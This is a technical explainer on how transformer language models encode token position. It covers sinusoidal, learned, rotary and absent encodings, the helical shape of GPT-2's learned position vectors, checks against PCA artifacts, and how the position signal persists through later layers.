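# How transformers represent token position under learned, sinusoidal and rotary encodings

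## Why a transformer needs position information, and how it is given

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Word order affects meaning, but attention, the network's central operation, compares tokens by content and has no built-in information about their order. Most designers therefore supply a position signal, either by adding a vector to each token at the input or by rotating the vectors that attention compares, though a few supply none. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, examine how the network represents position and how it uses that information, for instance to find the token just before the current one.

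### One attention head

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the architecture for machine translation. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which has 512 numbers in their base model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part, and each part adds its output to the vector it received. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. There is one at every token position, and a layer passes information to later layers by adding to it. (The 2017 model rescales the sum after every addition. GPT-2 and most later models rescale only the copy that a layer reads, so their stream is a plain sum.)

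Attention moves information between positions. It runs in parallel units called heads, eight per layer in the 2017 base model. From the stream vector $x_m$ at position $m$, a head computes a query $q_m = W_Q x_m$, a key $k_m = W_K x_m$ and a value $v_m = W_V x_m$, where the three matrices are learned weights. It then computes

$$a_{m,n} = \frac{q_m^\top k_n}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \alpha_{m,n} = \frac{e^{a_{m,n}}}{\sum_{j \in A(m)} e^{a_{m,j}}}, \qquad o_m = \sum_{n \in A(m)} \alpha_{m,n}\, v_n .$$

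Here $A(m)$ is the set of positions that position $m$ may attend to, $d_h$ is the number of components in each query and key vector, and $a_{m,n}$ is the attention score. The softmax in the middle formula turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{m,n}$, which sum to 1 for each query. The output $o_m$ is a weighted average of values, and another learned matrix maps it back into the residual stream. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_h$, because the dot product of $q$ and $k$ has variance $d_h$ if their components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

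### Attention without order

In these formulas, $m$ and $n$ are only labels. The score depends only on the two stream vectors, so if those vectors contain no information about position, the score cannot depend on it.

Without position information, a transformer processes a text as an unordered set of tokens (strictly, a set with repeats). Suppose the text is "dog bites man", with one token per word, and every token attends to all three. If the query of "bites" has a score of 2 with "dog", 0 with itself and 1 with "man", the attention weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the output at "bites" is the average of the three values with those weights. In "man bites dog", the embeddings are the same three vectors, so "bites" gets the same scores, weights and output. The feedforward part applies one function to each position separately, so it cannot introduce a difference. The second layer therefore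 starts from the same three vectors in another order. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so "bites" ends with the same vector in both texts. Xiao and Zhu (2023) state in *Introduction to Transformers* that neither attention nor feedforward layers take account of word order.

Language models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so $A(m)$ contains only the positions $1, \dots, m$. With the mask, "bites" gives a weight of 0.88 to "dog" and 0.12 to itself in "dog bites man", and 0.73 to "man" and 0.27 to itself in "man bites dog". Its output differs between the two sentences, so the symmetry no longer holds.

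Without position encodings, a single causally masked layer captures token order only partly. The last token of "dog bites man" and of "bites dog man" attends to the same three vectors, so its first-layer output is the same in both. From the second layer on, the outputs can differ, because "dog" and "bites" attended to different tokens in the first layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) traces how the mask gives earlier tokens more influence with each further layer.

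### Position vectors added at the input

Vaswani and colleagues add to the embedding of each token a vector that depends only on its position: $e_m = x_m + \mathrm{PE}(m)$. Their vectors consist of sines and cosines,

$$\mathrm{PE}(m)_{2i} = \sin(m\,\omega_i), \qquad \mathrm{PE}(m)_{2i+1} = \cos(m\,\omega_i), \qquad \omega_i = 10000^{-2i/d},$$

where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. Each pair of coordinates works like a clock hand. The fastest completes a turn in about 6.3 tokens and the slowest in roughly 63,000, with the others spaced geometrically between them.

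"Attention Is All You Need" chose the sinusoidal form on the hypothesis that a model could easily learn to attend by relative position. Moving $k$ places along the text turns pair $i$ of the encoding by the angle $k\omega_i$, wherever the move starts, so for a given $k$, $\mathrm{PE}(m+k)$ is a fixed linear function of $\mathrm{PE}(m)$. The dot product of two position vectors depends only on the distance between them, since $\mathrm{PE}(m)^\top \mathrm{PE}(n) = \sum_i \cos((m-n)\,\omega_i)$. An attention head, however, computes the dot product of a query and a key, after $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have transformed the sum of embedding and position vector. The model can therefore learn to use relative position, but the sinusoidal form doesn't force it to.

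Learned position vectors are stored in a table, one per position, rather than computed from a formula. Training adjusts them like any other weights. GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, works this way. Its smallest version has 1,024 position vectors of 768 numbers each, so it has no vector for position 1,025. On translation, Vaswani and colleagues found that learned and sinusoidal vectors gave nearly identical quality. They chose sinusoidal vectors because these might extend to texts longer than those in training.

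Both kinds of vector are absolute encodings, which mark a token as, say, the 57th regardless of which token attends to it. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) defines a relative encoding as one that makes the score depend on the offset $n - m$ between key and query. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) illustrates the difference with a small task. A model with one layer and one head receives random tokens and has to output the one $K$ places before the last. With learned vectors, the head must match the vector of the last position to the vector $K$ places earlier for every text length. Beyond the longest training text, it has only untrained vectors to match. With a relative encoding, the head can use the same offset for every length.

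### Rotary position embedding

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which adds no vector at all. It splits each query and key into $d_h/2$ pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair the rotation by an angle $\varphi$ is

$$\mathrm{Rot}(\varphi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{pmatrix}.$$

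Let $R(m)$ be the matrix that has the blocks $\mathrm{Rot}(m\theta_0), \mathrm{Rot}(m\theta_1), \dots$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The numbers $\theta_i$ are the rotary frequencies, in radians per token. The head compares $R(m)q_m$ with $R(n)k_n$ instead of $q_m$ with $k_n$, and the score, leaving out the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$, becomes

$$(R(m)\,q_m)^\top (R(n)\,k_n) = q_m^\top R(m)^\top R(n)\, k_n = q_m^\top R(n-m)\, k_n .$$

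The last step uses two facts about rotations. The transpose of a rotation is the rotation back by the same angle, so $R(m)^\top = R(-m)$. Rotations in the same plane add their angles, so $R(-m)R(n) = R(n-m)$. The score therefore depends on the two positions only through their offset, $n-m$. For a single pair of dimensions with frequency 1 and $q = k = (1, 0)$, the score is $\cos(n-m)$. A query at position 7 and a key at position 5 give $\cos(-2) \approx -0.42$, as do a query at 1,007 and a key at 1,005.

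This holds for given $q_m$ and $k_n$. Both are computed from the residual stream, so if the stream contains absolute position information from another source, such as the causal mask, the score can still depend on absolute position.

The standard frequencies are $\theta_i = 10000^{-2i/d_h}$, the same as in the sinusoidal vectors. They range from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, study Google's Gemma 7B, whose heads have 256 coordinates and so 128 frequencies. They also note that Meta's Llama 3 raises the base from 10,000 to 500,000, which slows most of the rotations.

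Su and colleagues listed the decay of dependency between tokens with distance as an advantage of RoPE. Barbero and colleagues dispute that RoPE necessarily produces this decay. If all entries of the query and key are equal, every pair of entries is aligned at distance zero. As the distance grows, the cosines at different frequencies drift out of step and their sum tends to fall. If the entries are instead random draws from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance, so it does not decay. Trained queries and keys need not resemble either case, so the formula alone does not determine how a rotary model treats distant tokens.

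A researcher at the trading firm Jane Street asked which encodings are possible if they transform queries and keys linearly, vary continuously with position, and make the attention score depend on position only through the offset between tokens. The transformation for an offset $t$ must then have the form $e^{tG}$ for some fixed matrix $G$. If we exclude cases that grow exponentially with distance, the remaining options are rotations, exponential decay, a combination of the two, an unusual family with polynomial terms, and the trivial case of no transformation.

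The trivial case is called NoPE ("no positional encoding"). The attention score is the plain dot product $q_m^\top k_n$, so the model can learn about order only from the causal mask.

### Where the signal enters

Added position vectors enter the residual stream, so they reach the first layer's queries, keys, values and feedforward part, and they persist into later layers unless something cancels them. RoPE instead rotates only the queries and keys, inside each attention layer. *Translution* (2025) shows that the input under RoPE is the bare token embedding and that the values are unchanged. With RoPE, position can therefore reach the stream only by influencing which values a head averages.

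In GPT-2, the position signal is in the residual stream from the start, so a researcher can follow what later layers do to it. If a researcher finds a position signal in the residual stream of a Llama or Gemma model, the network has computed it, and the researcher has to find out how.

### What current models use

Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, call RoPE the dominant approach in frontier language models and name Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Among open-weight models of 2026 the picture is more mixed. The fact sheets that Raschka compiles in *LLM Architecture Gallery* include these:

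| Model | Release | Position signal in attention |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite 4.1, 30B | April 2026 | RoPE |
| Google Gemma 4, 31B | April 2026 | p-RoPE, a variant without the lowest frequencies, in the layers that attend to the whole text |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 975B | July 2026 | a learned bias for relative position, in place of RoPE |
| Moonshot Kimi K3, 2.8T | July 2026 | NoPE in 24 layers; 69 layers of another type |
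| Meta, 29.6B | August 2026 | RoPE in 39 layers with a 2,048-token window, NoPE in 13 layers without one |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8, 27B | August 2026 | RoPE on part of each head in 16 layers; 48 layers of another type |

The layers "of another type" in Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 are recurrent. They process tokens one after another, so they track order even without a position encoding. NoPE therefore removes less information about order from these models than from a network made only of attention. No model in the table uses added position vectors, as GPT-2 does, but they remain important to interpretability because GPT-2 is small, open and the subject of much earlier work.

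### How researchers look inside

A probe is a simple model, often linear, trained to predict some quantity from internal activations. To probe for position, a researcher collects stream vectors $h$ at a given layer from many texts, records the position $t$ of each, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $w^\top h + b$ is as close to $t$ as possible. The researcher then tests how well the fitted probe predicts positions in texts not used for fitting.

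Principal component analysis needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. On raw stream vectors it would mostly pick up differences between words, so researchers average over texts first. For a given layer, let $\bar h(t)$ be the mean of the stream vectors at position $t$ over many texts, and $\bar h$ the mean over all positions as well. The difference $\bar h(t) - \bar h$ is the mean position vector. Averaging removes most of the content, except content tied to position, such as titles at the start of documents. In GPT-2, the leading components of the position vectors trace a helix.

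In ablation, the researcher sets a head's output to zero or to its average over many texts, or removes one direction from the residual stream by replacing $h$ with $h - (u^\top h)\,u$, where $u$ is a vector of length 1. The researcher then measures whether the model predicts the next token less well, or whether a head that attended to the previous token now attends somewhere else.

The methods measure different things, and a successful probe is easy to over-interpret. If position lay along a direction that every later weight matrix maps to zero, a linear probe would recover it perfectly, but removing it would change no prediction because the model does not use it. Ablation tests more directly whether the model uses position, but the altered vector may be unlike any that occurred in training, and that may cause the damage rather than the loss of position. Attention patterns also need careful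 interpretation because, as Barbero and colleagues note, researchers still debate whether a high attention score reflects a meaningful preference. A more specific test is to shift the position signal by a known amount, such as one place, and check whether the head's attention moves by the same amount.

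## The shape of position vectors added at the input

Sine and cosine functions determine the shape of sinusoidal position vectors. The architecture doesn't require learned position vectors to form a pattern, but in GPT-2 they lie close to a helix. Moving along the text changes these learned vectors in much the same way as it changes sinusoidal ones.

### Shifting a sinusoidal vector

Write $p_i(m) = (\sin m\omega_i, \cos m\omega_i)$ for pair $i$ of the sinusoidal vector at position $m$. The angle-addition formulas give

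$$p_i(m+k) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos k\omega_i & \sin k\omega_i \\ -\sin k\omega_i & \cos k\omega_i \end{pmatrix} p_i(m).$$

The matrix rotates each pair by the angle $k\omega_i$ (clockwise, because the sine comes first in each pair) and does not depend on $m$. For a pair with frequency 1, position 5 has the coordinates $(-0.96, 0.28)$. Rotating them clockwise by 1 radian gives $(-0.28, 0.96)$, the coordinates of position 6. The same rotation takes position 1,005 to position 1,006.

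Let $T_k$ be the matrix with these rotations along its diagonal, one for each pair. Then $\mathrm{PE}(m+k) = T_k\,\mathrm{PE}(m)$ for every $m$. A head applies the same learned matrices at every position, so those matrices can in principle include this shift.

Neighbouring positions differ almost entirely in the fast pairs, and the slow pairs separate positions that are far apart.

### The helix in GPT-2

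The 1,024 position vectors that GPT-2 small learns form a helix when plotted along three principal components, which hold about 90% of their variance. From each position to the next, the points move around the helix's axis and a little way along it. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reports that the pattern remains visible in GPT-2's intermediate layers.

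The vectors for the first and last positions, 0 and 1,023, lie well off the curve. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* describes a helix with the same two outliers in a much smaller network that has no feedforward layers. No later token attends to position 1,023. If the training texts are exactly 1,024 tokens long, that position also has no next token to predict, so its vector doesn't affect the loss that training minimizes. Position 0 is harder to explain. Perhaps the same special token opens every training text, or perhaps the vector differs because the first token can attend only to itself.

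The special-token explanation has support from BERT and ALBERT, two Google models with learned position vectors and no causal mask. *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* (Wennberg and Henter, 2024) found that the first and last vectors of an ALBERT model are outliers too. In ALBERT's training, one special token always occupies the first position and another the last. The network receives only the sum of token embedding and position vector. One could add any vector to the position vector and subtract it from the special token's embedding without changing the sum, so training leaves both partly arbitrary. The argument applies to GPT-2 only to the extent that one token occupied position 0 throughout training.

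The early positions also differ from the rest. In OpenAI's GPT-2 models the helix frays at its start. If the analysis leaves out the first 100 positions, the fraying disappears and three components hold substantially more of the variance. A separate analysis of those 100 positions shows that the models space them widely, which makes them easier to tell apart. (Each analysis finds its own three directions, so the plot for the first 100 positions is not a magnified piece of the full helix.)

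The position vectors form a clear helix in eight of nine GPT-2 models. The exception is GPT-2 XL, the largest of OpenAI's four, whose plot is only vaguely helical. Stanford researchers trained the other five models, which have the same design, on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Their helices are shakier and have more loops than OpenAI's, and three components account for less of their variance.

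### Similarity between points on a helix

An idealised helix has the points $p(t) = (r\cos\omega t,\; r\sin\omega t,\; ct)$, where $r$ is the radius, $\omega$ the angle per token and $c$ the advance along the axis per token. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean, so $t$ counts from the middle of the text. The dot product of two points is

$$p(t)^\top p(s) = r^2\cos\big(\omega(t-s)\big) + c^2\,t\,s .$$

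The cosine term depends only on the distance between the positions and makes the similarity rise and fall as the distance grows. The term $c^2ts$ depends on where in the text the two positions lie.

Suppose $r = 1$, $c = 0.001$ and the helix makes one turn every 400 tokens. Positions $-100$ and $100$ are half a turn apart and have a dot product of $-1.01$. Positions $-200$ and $200$ are a full turn apart and have a dot product of $0.96$. Positions $100$ and $500$ are also a full turn apart, and their dot product is $1.05$. In this example, increasing the distance from half a turn to a full turn changes the dot product by about 2, while moving both positions 300 tokens along the text changes it by less than 0.1.

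The squared distance between two points of the helix has no such dependence on place:

$$\lVert p(t)-p(s)\rVert^2 = 2r^2\big(1-\cos\omega(t-s)\big) + c^2(t-s)^2 .$$

On the example helix, positions a full turn apart are separated by 0.4 because the helix advances along its axis, whereas on a circle they would coincide. Positions half a turn apart on the helix are separated by 2.01.

In *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, Luo and Love (2025) measured this kind of similarity in trained models. They computed the cosine similarity (the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths) for every pair of position vectors, then averaged it over pairs the same distance apart. They examined GPT-2, several retrained copies of GPT-2 small, Meta's OPT, the science model Galactica and the code model CodeParrot.

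| Model | Training text | Similarity as distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | web pages | oscillates smoothly |
| OPT 350M | general text | oscillates, much like GPT-2 |
| OPT 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B | general text | no regular oscillation like GPT-2's |
| Galactica 125M, 1.3B | academic papers | oscillates |
| Galactica 6.7B | academic papers | mostly a steady fall |
| CodeParrot 110M | Python code | oscillates, in a pattern unlike GPT-2's |
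| CodeParrot 1.5B | Python code | differs from CodeParrot 110M and from GPT-2 of the same size |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | neuroscience articles | falls weakly until about 450 tokens, dips below zero, returns to zero |

Model size does not explain which models show the pattern. OPT shows it at 350 million parameters but not at smaller or larger sizes, while GPT-2 shows it at every size. In GPT-2 XL, the similarities between position vectors oscillate, but the three leading components show no clear helix, probably because the periodic structure extends over more than three components.

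Halvdansson (2025, *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*) trained an 89-million-parameter model on 256-token texts from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The learned position vectors vary smoothly but look quite unlike sinusoids, and their similarity decays with distance. The model was small and made only two passes through its data, so the result is weak evidence of what longer training would do, but it shows that a working language model can learn smooth position vectors without a clear period.

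BERT and ALBERT have more complicated curves. In the twelve versions that Wennberg and Henter analysed, the top three components account for only 23% to 50% of the variance. The leading components come in pairs of similar frequency, like a sine and a cosine, so each pair traces a circle. In ALBERT-base v2, the strongest frequencies correspond to 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over 512 positions. This resembles the sinusoidal design, which also combines slow and fast frequencies but uses far more of them.

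### Separation from token embeddings

If position vectors pointed in the same directions as the token embeddings they are added to, a change of position could have the same effect on later layers as a change of word. GPT-2 small largely avoids this problem. About 30 directions capture its position vectors very well, whereas its token embeddings spread across many more of the 768 available.

To measure how much the token and position directions overlap, we can rank the directions of embedding space by how strongly the token embeddings use them. Let $v_j$ be the unit vector for rank $j$, and let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the 30 main position directions. Then $v_j^\top \Pi\, v_j$ is 1 if $v_j$ lies entirely within the position subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. For a random direction, the expected value is 30/768, or about 0.04. In GPT-2 small, the high values are mostly among the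 directions that token embeddings use least. There is also a small, unexplained overlap at the very top of the ranking.

Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found that the largest cosine similarity between any token embedding and any position vector is 0.15. The token in that pair is a glitch token, a vocabulary entry on which language models behave erratically.

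The first layer's weights reflect the separation. Its query and key matrices respond to the strongest position directions much more than expected by chance, while the input weights of its feedforward part are nearly insensitive to them. The feedforward part therefore processes a word in much the same way at any position.

GPT-2 also encodes position in only a minority of the coordinates. *positional encoding visualization* (2022) ranks the coordinates by the size of their entries and estimates that about 200 of GPT-2's 768 are active, compared with about 40 in BERT. Both estimates are read from heatmaps and vary with the colour scale. The five strongest position directions in GPT-2 small are concentrated on roughly 40 coordinates.

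Perpendicular subspaces do not have to be sparse, so the sparsity needs a separate explanation. One candidate is layer normalisation, the rescaling that GPT-2 applies to the copy of the stream that each layer reads, which includes a learned multiplier for each coordinate. If position mostly has its own coordinates, a layer can use these multipliers to strengthen or weaken the position signal without altering the token's identity. I know of no experiment that isolates this cause.

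In BERT and ALBERT, the position vectors also vary along fewer dimensions than the word embeddings. Wennberg and Henter found that 8 components account for half of the variance in the position vectors of BERT-base (uncased), compared with 185 for the word embeddings.

### Whether principal components create the pattern

Principal component analysis tends to produce waves even from data that contain none. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's demonstration of these "phantom oscillations" in neuroscience, where signals that only change smoothly over time or space yield oscillating components. Position vectors also change smoothly from one position to the next, so waves in their principal components could be the same artifact.

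Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analyzed an extreme case, the random walk. Each point is the previous point plus a random step, so the path has no period. Yet for a walk of $n$ steps in very many dimensions, the $k$-th principal component follows $\cos(\pi k t/n)$ and accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. The cosines arise from the matrix of dot products between points. For long walks, the inverse of this matrix approaches one in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place, and such matrices have sinusoids as eigenvectors. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

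By this formula, the first three components of a random walk account for 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, a total of 83%. GPT-2 small's 90% is therefore weak evidence of any special structure. A random walk could also look like a helix when plotted, because its first component completes only half a cycle and so runs steadily from one end to the other, like the axis of a helix, while the next two oscillate around it.

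The two cases differ in the frequencies of their components. In the random walk, the second and third components complete 1 and 1.5 cycles and have unequal variances, so they trace a Lissajous figure. A helix needs two components of equal frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes phantom oscillations as having a different frequency in each component, with more variance at lower frequencies. Neither a true helix nor ALBERT's paired components, which have peaks at 15 and 49 turns, fit this description.

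Better evidence comes from measurements that don't use principal components. Teplica (2023), reviewing earlier work in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Counting in Distil-GPT2*, notes that individual coordinates of GPT-2's position vectors look approximately like triangle waves when plotted against position. A single coordinate of a random walk has no regular period. Triangle waves are also compatible with a smooth helix, because a sine wave of the same period accounts for 98.6% of a triangle wave's variance.

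Cosine similarities provide a second check. For a high-dimensional random walk that starts at the origin, the similarity between point $s$ and a later point $t$ is about $\sqrt{s/t}$, which only falls as $t$ grows. In GPT-2, the similarity falls, rises and falls again. The analysis cannot have introduced this oscillation, because the calculation uses the raw vectors. In a model like Halvdansson's, the similarities only decay, so a wavy plot of components would be poor evidence of periodicity.

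GPT-2's position vectors are periodic, but calling their shape a helix is an approximation based on only three components. About a tenth of the variance in GPT-2 small lies outside them.

### Why the vectors might curl

The most common explanation for the helix is that it makes relative position easy to use. Moving $k$ places along it means turning by $\omega k$ and advancing by $ck$, wherever the move starts. Many patterns in language, such as frequent word pairs, depend on how far apart tokens are and hardly at all on whether they occur at position 50 or 500.

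Several findings fit this account. *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Wennberg and Henter, 2021) tested how well distance alone predicts the dot products between learned position vectors. In ALBERT, distance explained more of the variation in these dot products for versions trained longer, which also scored better on language tasks. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports similar translation invariance in GPT-2 and conjectures that it arises because the training task is nearly the same at every offset.

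Placing position vectors on a straight line would also make every shift uniform, since moving $k$ places would add the same vector everywhere. But it would work poorly for attention, because the positional part of a score would be a linear function of the key's position $n$, at least before layer normalisation. The score could then peak at the earliest or latest token, but not at a chosen token in between. On a circle, the score can follow $\cos(\omega(n-m+k))$, which peaks $k$ places before the query's position $m$.

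Ease of shifting is thus a reason for the vectors to curve, but not for them to loop back toward their starting point, because a head can pick out a nearby token even if similarity peaks at distance zero and then fades without rising again.

Layer normalisation may explain why position vectors lie on a winding curve rather than a straight line. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and rescales the result to a fixed length, keeping only its direction, before applying learned multipliers and a learned offset. If a token embedding has length 1 and the vector for position $t$ is $t\,u$, where $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to the embedding, then after rescaling, the sums for positions 1 and 2 differ in direction by 0.32 radians, while those for positions 100 and 101 differ by only 0.0001. Smaller steps would keep the line short but crowd all the positions together. A winding curve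 can be long and still stay near the origin, which leaves room between neighbouring positions.

Gibson adds a reason for the vectors to keep a constant length. If a token embedding $x$ and a position vector $p_m$ are perpendicular, rescaling divides the token's part by

$$\lVert x + p_m\rVert \approx \sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert p_m\rVert^2}.$$

If a token embedding has length 4, the divisor is 5 with a position vector of length 3 and 8.5 with one of length 7.5. The same word would therefore reach the attention layer with different strengths at the two positions. If all position vectors have the same length, the divisor doesn't depend on position. Gibson found that in GPT-2 small, medium and large, the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after roughly the first 100 positions.

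Constant length alone does not imply a helix, since vectors scattered at random over a sphere also have constant length. Constant length, smoothness and uniform shifts together favour curves built from rotations, but they do not determine how many frequencies those curves contain. Layer normalisation cannot explain the differences between models, because GPT-2, OPT and Galactica all use it. Teplica suggests that periodic codes also have the advantages of being compact and easy for a network to store redundantly, which protects them against dropout, the random switching-off of units during training.

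Luo and Love examined three retrained copies of GPT-2 small with the same design as the original. One learned from text in normal order, one from reversed text and one from shuffled text. All three show only a weak decline in similarity, without the original's regular oscillation. Something in the training data or procedure must therefore contribute to the helix. Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillations help the model or are an artefact of training.

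## What happens to position vectors in later layers

GPT-2 adds its position vectors only once, before the first layer. If we average the residual stream at each position over many texts, the averages form a smooth curve at nearly every layer. The first few layers compute a new position signal in almost the same directions as the input vectors, so the later curve is not just the original one carried forward. Some feedforward neurons also switch on and off depending on position, regardless of the text.

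### Splitting the stream into averages

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each residual-stream vector into four parts. Let $h_{c,t}$ be the vector at position $t$ of text $c$ in some layer, with $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each. Then

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t},$$

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_{c,t} - \mu .$$

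The overall mean $\mu$ is the same for every text and position. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the mean position vector, the context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is how a text differs on average from the others, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting these three. Statisticians use the same split, called two-way analysis of variance, to separate the effects of two factors on a measurement.

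Take a single coordinate of the stream, two texts and three positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Mean of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Text B | 4 | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| Mean of position | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

The overall mean is 6. Subtracting it from the mean at each position gives position parts of $-3$, $-1$ and $4$, and subtracting it from each text's mean gives context parts of $-1$ for text A and $1$ for text B. For text A at position 3, the overall mean and the two parts sum to $6 + 4 - 1 = 9$. The actual value is 8, so the remainder is $-1$. The remainders are $0, 1, -1$ in text A and $0, -1, 1$ in text B, and they sum to zero along every row and column. In a real model, the same arithmetic applies to each coordinate separately.

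Averaging over only two texts leaves a lot of accidental content in the position part. Song and Zhong averaged over about 6,400 texts, which shrinks unrelated content by a factor of about 80 (the square root of 6,400). They left out the first token of each text because it distorts the results. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* shows the source of this distortion. In the middle layers of both GPT-2 and Llama, the average length of the stream vector spikes sharply at the first position.

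### Size and shape of the position part

Song and Zhong applied the split to four pretrained models, using up to 512 tokens per text. These are their averages across layers for OpenWebText:

| Model | Position signal | Estimated rank of position part | Relative size | Cosine with context part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | learned vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
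| BLOOM, 560M | penalty on attention scores that grows with distance | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2, 7B | RoPE | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The rank estimate counts the directions in which the mean position vectors vary by more than noise would explain. In GPT-2, it falls from 15 at the input to about 10 in the later layers, out of 768 possible directions. The strongest direction alone holds about half of the total variance of GPT-2's position part from the input through most of the network.

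The relative size is the strength of the position part along its strongest direction, divided by the strength of the whole stream, with its mean removed, along the stream's own strongest direction. In GPT-2 the ratio is still 0.97 after eight layers. This means that the direction in which the stream varies most is almost purely a position direction, not that position makes up 97% of the stream. The ratio then drops to 0.63 after ten layers and 0.08 after the twelfth and last. Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs position there, since the last layer's output goes straight into predicting the next token. On computer code the ratio falls earlier, to 0.81 after four layers and 0.49 after eight.

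In GPT-2 and BERT, the position and context parts are close to perpendicular, with cosines below the value of about 0.1 that Song and Zhong give for random vectors. BLOOM and Llama 2 are above that value, and Llama 2 reaches 0.32 on WikiText, so near-orthogonality is well supported only for the two models with added position vectors. Song and Zhong describe the measure as an average cosine in one place and a maximum in another, which makes the comparison with chance less exact. The context parts cluster by document. In GPT-2, the average cosine between two context parts is 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 across clusters.

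The remainder includes information about the individual token, which neither average can capture because the token varies with both text and position. Song and Zhong say the remainder is not negligible but do not analyse it in detail.

GPT-2's position part traces a spiral in layer after layer when plotted along its two leading components. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry* averages this part over texts and middle layers and finds a clear pattern in every pairing of its first six components, so two or three components don't show all of the structure.

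### Why a smooth curve looks like a spiral

Song and Zhong also prove a theorem that makes the spiral less surprising. Let $G$ be the matrix of cosine similarities between mean position vectors, and suppose these similarities change smoothly with position. Then $k$ low-frequency cosine waves can reproduce $G$ with an error of at most

$$\frac{6}{(8k)^m}\, D_m ,$$

where $D_m$ is the largest $m$-th order change in $G$ (taken in both positions at once), after rescaling positions to run from 0 to 1. For $k = 10$ and $m = 2$, the factor in front of $D_m$ is about 0.0009. A few slow waves are then enough, and a few slow waves plotted against each other give a winding curve. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the squared frequency coefficients of $G$.

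The main finding is that the position part stays smooth through the layers. Its low rank, low frequency and spiral shape all follow from this smoothness. The theorem is related to the phantom oscillations that appear in principal components of smooth data.

That smoothness doesn't seem to come from regularities in the texts, such as titles at the start. GPT-2's position part has much the same rank on computer code, and BLOOM's spiral persists even on tokens drawn at random. The smoothness does depend on the training data. Song and Zhong trained a small four-layer transformer on addition problems written as strings of at most 33 characters. Its position part was jagged, with the ten lowest frequencies accounting for only about half of the squared coefficients. The comparison is imperfect because an addition string ties content to position. With numbers of five to ten digits, the plus sign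 can appear only at positions 6 to 11, so the averages pick up the plus sign along with any position signal.

### A new helix after two layers

We can also isolate position by feeding GPT-2 small one token repeated 1,024 times, recording the residual stream at a given layer, and subtracting its mean over positions. Because the token never changes, the resulting vectors differ only by position. Before the first layer, they are exactly the learned position vectors minus their mean. At later layers, they show the position signal the network has built up, which is almost the same whichever token we repeat.

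At layer 2, after two layers have run (GPT-2's layers are numbered from 0), the result is again a helix, and it occupies almost the same subspace as the input helix. Canonical angles measure how close two subspaces are. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For the three leading directions of each helix, the angles are 8°, 9° and 10°. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would have angles close to 90°.

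The two helices lie in the same subspace but differ clearly within it, so a given position lies at a different point on each. A probe fitted to the input vectors would therefore give wrong positions at layer 2, even though it would be using the right directions. The later vectors are also sparser, with about a third as many entries far from zero, and nobody has explained why.

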